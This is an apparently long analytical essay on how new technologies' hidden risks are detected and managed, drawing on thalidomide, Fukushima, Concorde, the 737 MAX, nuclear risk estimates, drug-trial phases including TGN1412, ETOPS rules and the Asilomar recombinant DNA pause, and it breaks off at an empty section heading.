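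Lenz telephoned Grünenthal on 15 November. The company withdrew the drug eleven days later, after a newspaper published his suspicions. In Australia, the obstetrician William McBride had reached the same conclusion. He wrote to *The Lancet* that almost 20 per cent of babies whose mothers had taken the drug had severe abnormalities, compared with the usual rate of about 1.5 per cent. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, and about 40 per cent of them died around the time of birth.

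By the late 1950s some drug companies were testing new medicines on pregnant animals, so Grünenthal could have looked for this kind of harm. The company might still have missed it, because rats and mice are much less sensitive to the drug than people are. Scientists didn't produce the typical deformities in rabbits until 1962. McBride could see the effect because it was large and the deformities were unusual. If the drug had raised the rate of common birth defects from 1.5 to 1.7 per cent, no doctor could have noticed the increase among his own patients.

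### Backups that fail together

Engineers often protect against surprises by adding a backup, but a backup helps much less if the same event can disable both it and the main system. Suppose two generators share a room that floods in one of every 1,000 emergencies. They will fail together at least that often, however reliable each one is otherwise, and adding ten more to the room will hardly help.

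The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, had thirteen emergency diesel generators for six reactors. When a huge earthquake cut off its outside power on 11 March 2011, three reactors were running. They shut down automatically, and the twelve generators not under maintenance started. The reactors still needed cooling, because their fuel keeps producing heat long after a shutdown.

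About fifty minutes later, a tsunami some fourteen metres high reached the plant. The company, Tepco, had prepared for waves of about six metres, and the ground around reactors 1 to 4 was only ten metres above the sea. Most of the generators were in basements and relied on seawater pumps on the shore for cooling, so the flood disabled them. Two air-cooled generators stood above the water, but they couldn't deliver power because their switchgear was in flooded basements. Only one generator, also air-cooled, kept supplying power, because both it and its switchgear stayed dry. It saved reactors 5 and 6, which stood on higher ground, but the three reactors that had been running when the earthquake struck melted down.

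Other industries have made the same mistake. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways Boeing 747 that lost all four engines in volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean in June 1982. The industry had thought losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The crew restarted the engines after gliding out of the ash. In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 destroyed itself 39 seconds into its first flight. A number had grown too large for its guidance computer, which shut down. The backup ran identical software and shut down for the same reason.

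### Did somebody see it coming?

Many researchers doubt that such disasters are real surprises. The British sociologist Barry Turner read 84 official accident reports for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) and found that warnings had usually built up for years. During this "incubation period", as he called it, events occur that do not fit what people believe about a hazard, but nobody connects them. Staff may share a mistaken assumption, dismiss complaints from outsiders or concentrate on a different danger. In October 1966 a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and houses in Aberfan, Wales, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. Local officials had written to the National Coal Board in 1963 about the danger to the school, and other heaps in the area had slid before.

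The European Environment Agency reached a similar conclusion about slower disasters in two collections of case studies, both called *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001 and 2013. In 1898, for example, a British factory inspector described the harm done by asbestos dust, but Britain did not ban the last common form of asbestos until 1999.

A government that acted on every warning would also act on false ones. In the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, and judged that only four were. In most of the rest, the danger was real or scientists had not yet settled the question. This is good evidence against the critics' lists, but it does not show that 95 per cent of warnings are right, because Hansen and Tickner counted a false alarm only if a government had acted on it. They therefore left out mistaken warnings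 that officials rightly ignored. Turner's study has a similar gap, because he started from disasters and looked backwards, so neither study measures how often warnings turn out to be true.

People also overestimate how obvious a warning was once they know what followed. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Those who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34 per cent on average. Students told that the British had won judged that the same facts made a British victory 57 per cent likely. Students told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among those who did not know the result. In another experiment Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they had not been told the result, but it still influenced their answers.

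Everyone who writes an accident report is prone to hindsight bias. Inquiries can limit it by relying on documents written before the accident, since knowledge of the outcome could not have influenced them.

### Unknown or ignored

Some accidents come from hazards that are already understood. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. Downer contrasts this with epistemic accidents, since existing science was enough to know that the panel needed bolts.

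For harder cases, an investigator can ask four questions, using only evidence from before the accident:

1. Had anyone described this particular way of failing, or would a normal check at the time have revealed it?
2. Was there evidence that made this warning stronger than others that came to nothing?
3. Did the warning reach somebody who could act?
4. Was there a precaution worth its cost, given how likely the danger seemed then?

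If the answer to the first question is no, the hazard was unknown in practice. If all four answers are yes, somebody ignored the hazard. It helps to ask experts who do not know what happened, and to mix in warnings about dangers that never appeared.

In the Aloha accident, the failure of the straps was close to an unknown hazard. Boeing's tests supported the belief that the straps would stop a crack, and there is little sign that anyone had warned that small cracks could join too quickly for the straps to stop them. Another 737 had broken up over Taiwan in 1981 after severe corrosion, which might have raised doubts, but the damage was in the lower part of its fuselage. The decay of the joints, however, was a known hazard. Boeing had described it, airlines had found cracks, and the warnings had reached both Aloha and the FAA. Inspecting the remaining joints would have cost far less than losing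 an aircraft.

For Fukushima, the answers to the first three questions are yes. In 2008 Tepco's own staff calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. They based this on a government assessment of where large earthquakes could occur. Geologists had also found traces of a great tsunami that struck in the year 869. Senior managers saw the result and asked an engineering society to study the method further. Tepco gave the figure to its regulator four days before the disaster.

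Japanese judges have disagreed about the fourth answer. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen for failing to act. In June 2025 a higher court overturned the order, finding that the forecast had not been reliable enough to require them to shut down the plant. But even a doubtful forecast can justify a cheap precaution, and by that standard Tepco ignored the hazard. Watertight doors, or a generator and switchgear on higher ground, would have cost much less than closing the reactors.

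## When one design's record applies to the next

Passengers board new types of airliner within months of the first delivery, and they have mostly been right to trust them, even though tests can miss important hazards. Downer calls this the aviation paradox. Regulators require critical systems to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. No test can show that a system meets this requirement, because a single copy would have to run for about 114,000 years to log that many hours. Yet the predictions that regulators accept before an aircraft enters service seem to come true.

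### The billion-hour requirement

Officials derived the requirement from accident statistics. They estimated that airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and that failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. For new aircraft, they aimed for no more than one accident from system failures per ten million flight-hours. They assumed that about 100 failures could destroy an aircraft and divided the risk equally among them, which allowed each failure no more than once per billion flight-hours.

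Manufacturers meet this requirement on paper by adding backups and multiplying the failure rates. If two components each fail on one flight in 10,000, both should fail on only one in 100 million, so the manufacturer can test each to the one-in-10,000 standard. This assumes that the components fail independently, which the generators at Fukushima did not. If one failure in a hundred disables both, they will fail together about once in a million flights, and tests cannot rule out a shared risk that small.

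Accident data support the overall target. In the ten years to 2003, investigators named the aircraft itself as the primary cause of 19 hull losses (aircraft destroyed or damaged too badly to be worth repairing), according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2004). Western-built jets flew roughly 340 million hours in that time, or one such loss per 18 million hours. Another 50 losses had no settled cause. If the aircraft was the primary cause of the same share of those, the rate was still only about one per 13 million hours.

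The data cannot confirm the figure for any single system. The 2026 edition of Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* counts 1.97 billion flight-hours by Western-built jets since 1959. Even if all those jets had carried the same system and it had never failed, the rule of three would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that its failure rate was below about 1.5 per billion hours. Downer is right that airliners are astonishingly reliable, but he goes too far in treating their record as confirming the billion-hour calculations.

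### Design stability

Downer's explanation is that aviation officials don't really rely on those calculations. They look at how earlier aircraft performed, satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and expect the new aircraft to be about as reliable as the old ones. This works because airlines fly large numbers of similar aircraft for many hours a day, long enough for rare faults to appear. Investigators trace the causes, and engineers correct the design. Manufacturers then change little else, so that what they have learned still applies to the next model.

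Downer calls this last habit design stability, an industry's reluctance to change a proven design except in small steps. It matters because the lessons are often very specific. After the Aloha accident, engineers knew much more about cracks between rivets in glued aluminium joints, but that knowledge would help little with a carbon-fibre fuselage. Boeing collects such lessons in a volume called *Design Objectives and Criteria*, which its engineers consult when they plan a new aircraft.

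Predicting reliability takes less understanding than improving it. If a manufacturer copied a mediocre aircraft exactly, regulators could predict the copy's accident rate quite well from the original's record, without knowing what caused any of the crashes. To lower that rate, someone would have to find out the causes.

Keeping designs stable can also delay improvements. An aircraft whose wings and body merge into one shape might burn much less fuel, but airlines still buy aircraft with tube-shaped bodies and separate wings. Manufacturers often wait until air forces, which accept more risk, have used a new technology for years before adopting it, so military pilots in effect do some of the testing for civil aviation.

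### Concorde

Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, kept little of the design inherited from earlier airliners. It cruised at 1,354 miles an hour, more than twice as fast as other airliners. Flying that fast required a triangular wing, heat-resistant alloys, unusual landing gear and a nose that tilted so that the pilots could see the runway. Concorde entered service in 1976 and had no fatal accident until 25 July 2000, when an Air France Concorde caught fire while taking off from Paris. All 109 people on board and four on the ground died.

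After the Concorde crash, newspapers praised the aircraft's earlier safety record as one of the best in aviation. The AirSafe Journal's *Perception of Risk in the Wake of the Concorde Accident* (2000) pointed out that the newspapers were counting years instead of flights. Estimates of the number of Concorde flights vary.

| Source | Concorde | Boeing 737 |
|---|---|---|
| AirSafe, to mid-2000 | under 80,000 | over 80 million |
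| Downer, 1976–2003 | about 50,000 | about 232 million |
| Calculated from Boeing's accident rates, to 2003 | about 88,000 | about 100 million |

Downer's figure for Concorde is probably too low, and his figure for the 737 is almost certainly too high. Boeing counted about 430 million flights by all Western-built jets up to 2003, and his figure would mean the 737 made more than half of them. His argument still holds with corrected figures, because the 737 flew more than a thousand times as often as Concorde.

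By the rule of three, Concorde's 80,000 flights without a loss show only that its loss rate was probably below 37.5 per million flights. Western-built jets averaged 1.65 hull losses per million flights from 1959 to 2003. An aircraft ten times as dangerous would have had about a one in four chance of completing 80,000 flights without a loss.

The crash took Concorde's rate from zero to 11.36 per million flights, about seven times the average. Downer concludes that Concorde was an order of magnitude less reliable than ordinary airliners, but a single crash is weak evidence for that too. An aircraft type of average safety would have had about a one in seven chance of crashing at least once in 88,000 flights.

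Concorde's tyre failures are better evidence. France's accident investigators, the BEA, found 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tyres, about one for every 1,400 flights. In six of them, debris had pierced the fuel tanks, according to the BEA's *Concorde Accident Report* (January 2002). The worst case was at Washington in June 1979, when two tyres failed during take-off and pieces of wheel and rubber made holes in three tanks. Fuel leaked at four kilograms a second, but the crew landed safely 24 minutes later.

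The manufacturer studied the Washington incident and found that burst tyres were more likely and more dangerous than officials had assumed when they certified the aircraft. By 1982 Concorde had stronger wheels and tyres, a warning system for low tyre pressure and an extra inspection before each take-off. But the manufacturer judged the risk of fire to be limited, partly because the holes at Washington had been small. After tests in 1980, engineers decided the underside of the wings did not need protection.

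In Paris, a tyre ran over a strip of metal that had fallen off another airliner five minutes earlier. A large piece of rubber struck the underside of a fuel tank. The impact bent the tank's skin and pushed the fuel inside, and the combined effect tore out a panel. Fuel poured out and caught fire almost at once. The BEA had never seen a tank fail this way on a civil aircraft.

IEEE Spectrum's *Burst and Crash Ground the Concorde* described a 1993 tyre explosion at Heathrow as "almost like a dress rehearsal for a catastrophe", though the resemblance was easier to see after the crash. Engineers knew that tyres burst and pierced tanks, but not that a tank could rupture as one did in the crash. BEA's *Concorde Recommendations* called experience with the aircraft "particularly limited" and noted that some of its systems malfunctioned more often than those of other airliners. In 2000, the 737 fleet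 made as many flights every ten days as Concorde had made in its entire service life. If 737s had had the same fault and crashed from it at the same rate per flight, a fleet that size would probably have had its first such crash within weeks.

Concorde returned to service in November 2001 with flexible linings in its tanks and new tyres. It retired two years later.

### Nuclear reactors

Reactors have even less operating experience. The roughly 400 in operation in 2011 ran for at most 3.5 million hours a year in total, while airliners flew 78 million hours in 2025. Reactors also vary more than airliners do. Some use ordinary water for cooling, and others use gas or heavy water. Each type has several generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local risks such as earthquakes. Regulators therefore have to rely on tests and calculations more than aviation officials do.

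The best-known calculation is the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team studied two American plants, listed chains of failures that could melt the core, and multiplied the probabilities along each chain. They estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Reviewers later found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary.

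By the time of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Five cores had melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. That is one melted core per 2,900 reactor-years, or one accident per 4,800 if Fukushima counts once. Counting partial melting in early plants, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, raises the rate. Downer cites a range of one serious accident per 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years. If Rasmussen's estimate had applied to every reactor, the chance of three or more accidents in 14,500 reactor-years would have been about 1 in 27.

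The nuclear industry replies that Rasmussen's estimate did not apply to every reactor. Chernobyl's design could become unstable at low power and had no Western-style containment building, and Fukushima had poor protection against tsunamis. At Three Mile Island, the containment kept in nearly all the radioactive material. American operators have since created an organisation to inspect each other's plants and share reports of failures. The United States has had one meltdown at a commercial light-water plant, the kind Rasmussen studied, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. His estimate implies about a one-in-five chance of at least one meltdown over that period, so the American record is consistent with his estimate.

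This is a fair reply, but Downer points out that if an accident at one kind of reactor proves nothing about another, then years of safe operation at one prove nothing about the other either. The industry cannot leave out Chernobyl and still count the safe years of other Soviet-designed plants. The more narrowly it defines a relevant reactor, the less experience it has to support any estimate.

More recent estimates still differ widely. In "Of Disasters and Dragon Kings" (2017), Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette estimated from past accidents that there is a 50% chance of another as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years. Westinghouse calculates that its AP1000 reactor, which can cool itself for three days without pumps or outside power, would suffer core damage about once in two million reactor-years. To support that figure with operating experience alone, 400 such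 reactors would have to run for 15,000 years without core damage. The AP1000 may well be much safer than older designs, but the evidence for that comes from its engineering rather than its operating record.

Nuclear companies can still learn from each other when their plants are similar. The valve that stuck at Davis-Besse in 1977 was an accurate warning for Three Mile Island because the same company had designed both reactors. France built its fleet in a few standard series, which let its operator, EDF, apply one plant's lessons to many others, but also meant that many plants could share the same fault. After inspectors found cracks in safety pipes at the Civaux plant in late 2021, EDF shut down about a dozen reactors to check or repair their pipes.

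### The 737 MAX

An established design can also give people too much confidence in the parts that have changed. Boeing first sold the 737 in the 1960s, when engines were narrow and a low aircraft was easy to load. In 2011, to compete with a new Airbus, Boeing decided to put larger engines on the 737 instead of designing a replacement. The 737 sat too low for the engines to hang in the usual place, so engineers mounted them further forward, where they tended to push the nose up in some conditions.

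Boeing responded with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. According to the University of Michigan's *Boeing 737 MAX*, the FAA certified existing technology less strictly and treated the new 737 as largely the same as approved models. Airlines also wanted their pilots to switch to the new plane without expensive simulator training. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

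Engineers first designed MCAS for fast, steep turns. They later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit on each tail movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It relied on one sensor, a small vane that measured the angle of the oncoming air. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake in normal flight, pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. It therefore classed such a failure as "major", which may happen as often as once in 100,000 hours, rather than catastrophic. Because of this classification, the billion-hour requirement did not protect passengers from MCAS.

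The MAX entered service in May 2017. On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, but the crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that moved the tail. They did not clearly report what had happened. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people.

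That December the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about fifteen more such crashes over its lifetime. It had told pilots how to respond, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. Daniels (2020) notes in *The Boeing 737 MAX Accidents* that both aircraft that crashed were less than four months old.

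Indonesian investigators blamed the single sensor, Boeing's assumptions about pilots and the missing information, along with mistakes by the airline's mechanics and crew. A panel of aviation regulators from several countries found that the FAA had never assessed MCAS as a complete system, because information about it was scattered across separate documents. Regulators worldwide grounded the MAX. In November 2020 the FAA cleared it to fly with software that compared two sensors, activated only once per event and could not overpower the pilot.

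According to Boeing, the MAX had 0.27 fatal hull losses per million flights by the end of 2025, compared with 0.08 for the previous generation of 737. Both MAX losses happened before the grounding. The long record of the older 737s was good evidence about the parts Boeing had kept, but it contained no information about MCAS.

A design's safety record applies to a new aircraft only if the factory still builds it properly. In January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX lost a panel that was missing its bolts. The fault was in manufacture, not design. Factory workers had removed the panel to repair rivets, and the NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, instructions and supervision. The older 737-900ER used the same panel design and had flown more than 11 million hours without such a failure. Downer sees the missing bolts and the MAX crashes as signs that Boeing's managers had lost the caution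 that made its earlier aircraft reliable, though he warns against drawing large conclusions from so few cases.

### Large changes that worked

The strongest evidence against Downer's argument is that airlines have adopted some large changes safely. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces electronically. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner to do this digitally. The original A320 family has had 0.07 fatal hull losses per million flights, compared with 0.27 for the 737s that Boeing was selling when the A320 appeared. Part of the gap may reflect which airlines flew them and when, but there is little evidence here that fly-by-wire made airliners less safe.

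Downer replies that air forces had used fly-by-wire controls and composite materials for decades, so neither was really untried. But the A320's early safety record was worse than its later average. By January 1992 three had crashed, killing 182 people, and in at least two of these accidents the crew seem to have misunderstood what the automation was doing. Military experience had shown that the electronics could work, but not how airline pilots would handle the new cockpit.

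Boeing's figures to 2025 include no fatal hull loss for the 787, whose fuselage and wings are mostly carbon fibre. The figures leave out the crash of Air India 171 because investigators had not established its cause. The aircraft's most serious early trouble came from another innovation, its large lithium-ion batteries. Boeing had predicted that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight-hours. In January 2013, two overheated within nine days, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours in total. Nobody died, but regulators grounded the aircraft for three months.

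These cases suggest that Downer is right about predictions but too strict about innovation. He argues that regulators should have refused to approve Concorde because it was so unlike earlier airliners. By that standard, they should also have refused the first jets, which crashed far more often than later jets but provided the experience that made the later ones safer.

His theory also risks becoming circular, because he can call a change incremental if it succeeds and radical if it fails. To avoid this, assessors would have to classify each change before the aircraft enters service, based on where the part has already flown, under what conditions, and what happened when it failed. Boeing had already used a version of MCAS on a military tanker, but unlike the MAX's version, it compared two sensors and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the controls. The tanker's record was therefore little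 evidence of how safe MCAS would be on the MAX.

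## Putting a technology into use before its risks are known

When an older design's safety record does not apply to a new one, somebody has to use the new one before anyone knows how dangerous it is. Officials can forbid its use, allow it freely, or let a few people take the risk first.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, officials could easily change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". For example, when the first US safety standards for cars took effect in 1968, Americans already owned tens of millions of cars without the equipment they required, and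 many of those cars stayed on the road for years.

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply, and to keep alternatives available, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He therefore preferred many small units to a few large ones. If a country orders ten nuclear plants at once and the design turns out badly, it has already spent most of the money. He found similar problems in high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle, which all took years to build and cost a great deal before anyone used them.

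Small units make a technology more flexible, but they often cost more to run. Collingridge went further and argued that people should avoid any decision they cannot take in small steps, which would rule out some useful projects. Genus and Stirling also point out that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could influence the companies and officials in charge of it.

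### Trial and error, or precaution

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, thought the greater danger was too much caution. He made the case in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter dated four days after the accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that people learn from mistakes, so if officials allow only activities guaranteed to be harmless, they will never allow anything new. The steam engine would have failed such a test. Fewer trials also leave more faults hidden.

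Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts anticipation, or preventing harm in advance, with resilience, the ability to recover from harm and learn from it. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only if officials know what harm to expect, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience needs less foresight but more money and knowledge. They cite an estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income reduces a middle-aged factory worker's risk of death about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because good health also helps people earn more.

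Forbidding a trial can lead to deaths. If officials had kept airbags off the market until they were harmless to children, the delay would have led to far more deaths than it prevented. But officials could have acted on the early warnings from General Motors' engineers by requiring tests with child-sized dummies, without banning airbags.

Defenders of the precautionary principle want officials to act on such warnings before the evidence is complete. San Francisco adopted a version in 2003. It bars the city from treating a lack of full scientific certainty as a sufficient reason to delay protective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Wildavsky and Wildavsky object that such a rule lets officials ignore any harm the measures do. Some officials may use it that way, but the wording doesn't require them to ignore that harm, and it doesn't require proof that a product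 is safe.

The defenders' main reply to Wildavsky is that people cannot undo some mistakes. Manufacturers began putting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators around 1930 because the gases were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, but the gases last for decades, and scientists do not expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until about 2066.

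Defenders also object that a trial may harm people other than those who run it. Unlike a test pilot, who accepts a risk to himself, the children injured by thalidomide had no say. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, so the disagreement is partly about how often such cases arise.

Whether it makes sense to study a technology's risks before using it depends partly on how long the study would take. Suppose a new chemical would save 100 lives a year, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it would kill 50,000 people before anyone could stop it, which is 500 deaths on average. A two-year study that was sure to reveal the danger would be worth doing, because 200 people would die as a result of the delay. With a ten-year study, 1,000 people would die, so using the chemical at once would be better on average.

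Wildavsky's argument is therefore strongest when failures are small, show up quickly and can be reversed, and the people at risk have accepted the risk. The case for precaution is strongest when there is a specific reason to fear severe or permanent harm, waiting would do little harm, and researchers can settle the question in the meantime. The calculation does not show whether it is fair to risk one group's lives to save another's. Its result also depends heavily on the 1 per cent figure, which may be impossible to estimate for a new technology.

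### What each phase of a drug trial can detect

Staged exposure is a compromise between banning a technology and releasing it to everyone. A few people face the risk first, and more follow only if the results are good. Drug companies try new medicines on people this way, after testing them on animals.

The last column of this table gives the rarest side effect that each phase would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least once, calculated with the rule of three. The numbers of people are typical examples.

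| Phase | Main purpose | People given the drug | Rarest side effect likely to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find doses that people can tolerate | 36 | 1 in 12 |
| 2 | See whether the drug seems to work | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | Compare it with a placebo or existing treatment | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| After approval | Watch for rare or slow harm | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |

The figure for phase 1 comes from the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), which examined British trials of drugs that nobody had taken before. Those trials usually tested several doses, giving each to about six people. If one person in ten reacted badly to a dose, more than half of six-person groups would include no one who reacted badly.

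Doctors also have to recognise a side effect when it appears. A rare liver disease stands out, but a heart attack may have nothing to do with the drug. If a drug raised the share of patients who had heart attacks from 1 to 1.5 per cent, researchers would need about 7,700 people on the drug and as many on a placebo to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

A trial that is too short can miss delayed harm, however many patients it includes. Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, seemed safe for the liver in 43 patients who took it for two or four weeks. In a longer trial in 1993, a patient's liver suddenly began to fail in the thirteenth week. Doctors stopped the drug for everyone, but the damage continued to develop. Five patients died, and two survived only after liver transplants. Researchers later gave the drug to infected woodchucks, which began to get sick only around the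 twelfth week (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*).

### The TGN1412 trial

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412 at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London. The drug was an antibody that activated the immune system's T cells. Its German developer, TeGenero, hoped to use it against leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Monkeys had tolerated 500 times the men's dose, relative to body weight.

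Staff gave the first man his infusion at 8.00 and started another every ten minutes. By 9.00 six men had received the drug, and the other two received a placebo. The six fell ill within one to two hours of their doses, so staff had almost no time to see how the first man reacted before they dosed the sixth. Their immune systems had released large amounts of proteins that cause inflammation, a reaction known as a cytokine storm. By midnight all six needed intensive care, and several of their organs were failing. They all survived, though *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody research, notes that some had permanent injuries.

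TeGenero had considered this reaction and called the risk low. The ethics committee asked about the £2,000 payment per volunteer, which it found unusually high. But according to the Royal Statistical Society, neither the committee nor the regulator's medical assessor questioned how quickly staff would dose the men, although leaving a gap between volunteers was already standard advice. The regulator later found that staff had followed the approved plan. If the plan had required them to wait a day after dosing the first man, he would probably have been the only one harmed.

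The monkeys were a poor guide because their immune systems differed from people's. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers choose human doses, attributes the failure to differences in how the drug's target was distributed on certain T cells. TeGenero had calculated the human dose by dividing a dose that was harmless to monkeys by a large safety factor, but that could not make up for a reaction that monkeys did not have.

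The drug's novelty also made the record of earlier trials a poor guide to its risks. That record came mostly from conventional chemical drugs, though commentators used it to reassure the public that such trials rarely hurt anyone. The regulator could not easily produce separate figures for antibodies, because its databases of trials and of bad reactions shared no identifiers. The figures the Royal Statistical Society obtained covered only 17 first trials of biological drugs, such as antibodies, in healthy volunteers, and one of the 17 was the TGN1412 trial.

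From May 2006, British officials sought extra expert advice before approving trials of this kind. That December, a government-appointed group led by Gordon Duff made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). The group wanted staff testing novel, higher-risk drugs to dose one person and then wait, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*.

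The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* now recommends this for the first dose in every group, unless researchers can justify an exception. Researchers may also give one person a placebo at the same time, so that nobody can tell from the timetable who has received the drug. When choosing the starting dose, they have to consider both the smallest dose likely to have any effect in people and the largest dose that did not harm animals.

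### Twin-engine airliners over oceans

Aviation officials used staged exposure to decide how far a twin-engine airliner could fly from an airport. If one engine fails, the aircraft has to land before the other fails too. American rules long kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at their speed on one engine, which ruled out many direct routes across oceans. The FAA then extended the limit in steps under a scheme called ETOPS (extended operations). The dates below come from the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), and the engine shutdown rates come from the current rules in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*.

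| Longest diversion | First allowed | Maximum engine shutdowns per 100,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | Original limit | None set under ETOPS |
| 75 minutes | 1977, in the Caribbean | 5 |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 5 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 2 |
| 207 minutes | 2000, in the North Pacific only | 1 |

Under the standard route to approval, a combination of aircraft and engine must first log about 250,000 engine-hours in service. An engine that just meets the three-hour standard would shut down about five times in that period. One with a shutdown rate two and a half times as high would average twelve or thirteen shutdowns, and would have five or fewer in only about one in 67 such periods. The trial period is therefore long enough to reveal a poor engine, and nearly all the shutdowns end in safe landings.

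Under the FAA's 1988 guidance, a twin-engine airplane and engine combination with a higher rate of engine shutdowns could start with approval to fly up to 120 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at its speed on one engine. The limit could rise to 180 minutes after a year if the manufacturers reduced the shutdown rate. They had to find and correct the cause of each shutdown where possible. The FAA continues to monitor the worldwide rate after approval and can withdraw permission.

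Officials mainly fear losing both engines, which happens far too rarely to measure this way. Defense Daily calculated that, at the strictest rate in the table, a twin-engine aircraft would have one engine shutdown in about 6,200 eight-hour flights. The chance that the other engine would then fail during a three-hour diversion is about one in 33,000. Multiplying the two gives one double failure in roughly 200 million flights.

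That multiplication assumes the engines fail independently. In August 2001 an Air Transat Airbus lost both engines over the Atlantic because the crew, unaware of a fuel leak, had fed fuel from the good side to the leaking one. They glided to the Azores, and all 306 people on board survived. The ETOPS rules therefore also cover fuel warnings, electrical power and maintenance, including limits on doing the same work on both engines at once.

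Twin-engine airliners made fewer than 1,000 of these flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, the rate of engine shutdowns fell by more than half. Starting with the Boeing 777, the FAA has let manufacturers replace much of the service experience with testing and lessons from earlier aircraft. This saves time, but it relies on the new engine having no important fault that the tests and older engines didn't reveal.

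### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. They had no safety record comparable to the engine failures that aircraft makers could count before asking to fly further. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment.

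In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to pause two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into bacteria or other viruses where it could multiply. The pause was voluntary, but researchers appear to have observed it.

In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead, with stricter precautions where the danger seemed greater. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The group wanted to postpone the riskiest work, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded.

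Experiments then suggested that the danger was smaller than many had feared. For example, researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus. The institutes began to relax the rules substantially in 1979, and by the early 1980s most of this research needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. In 1982 US regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

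James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the pause as a mistake that had alarmed the public and delayed research over an imaginary danger. Berg continued to defend it, arguing that scientists had won public trust by acting openly.

The lack of accidents in the 1970s could mean either that the precautions worked or that there was little danger. Laboratories later did far more of these experiments with far fewer precautions, and no known epidemic followed. That is good evidence that most of the early rules for ordinary experiments were stricter than necessary. But nobody had that evidence in 1974, and the pause lasted only about seven months. Watson's criticism applies better to the rules that stayed in force for several more years than to the pause.

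### What staged exposure assumes

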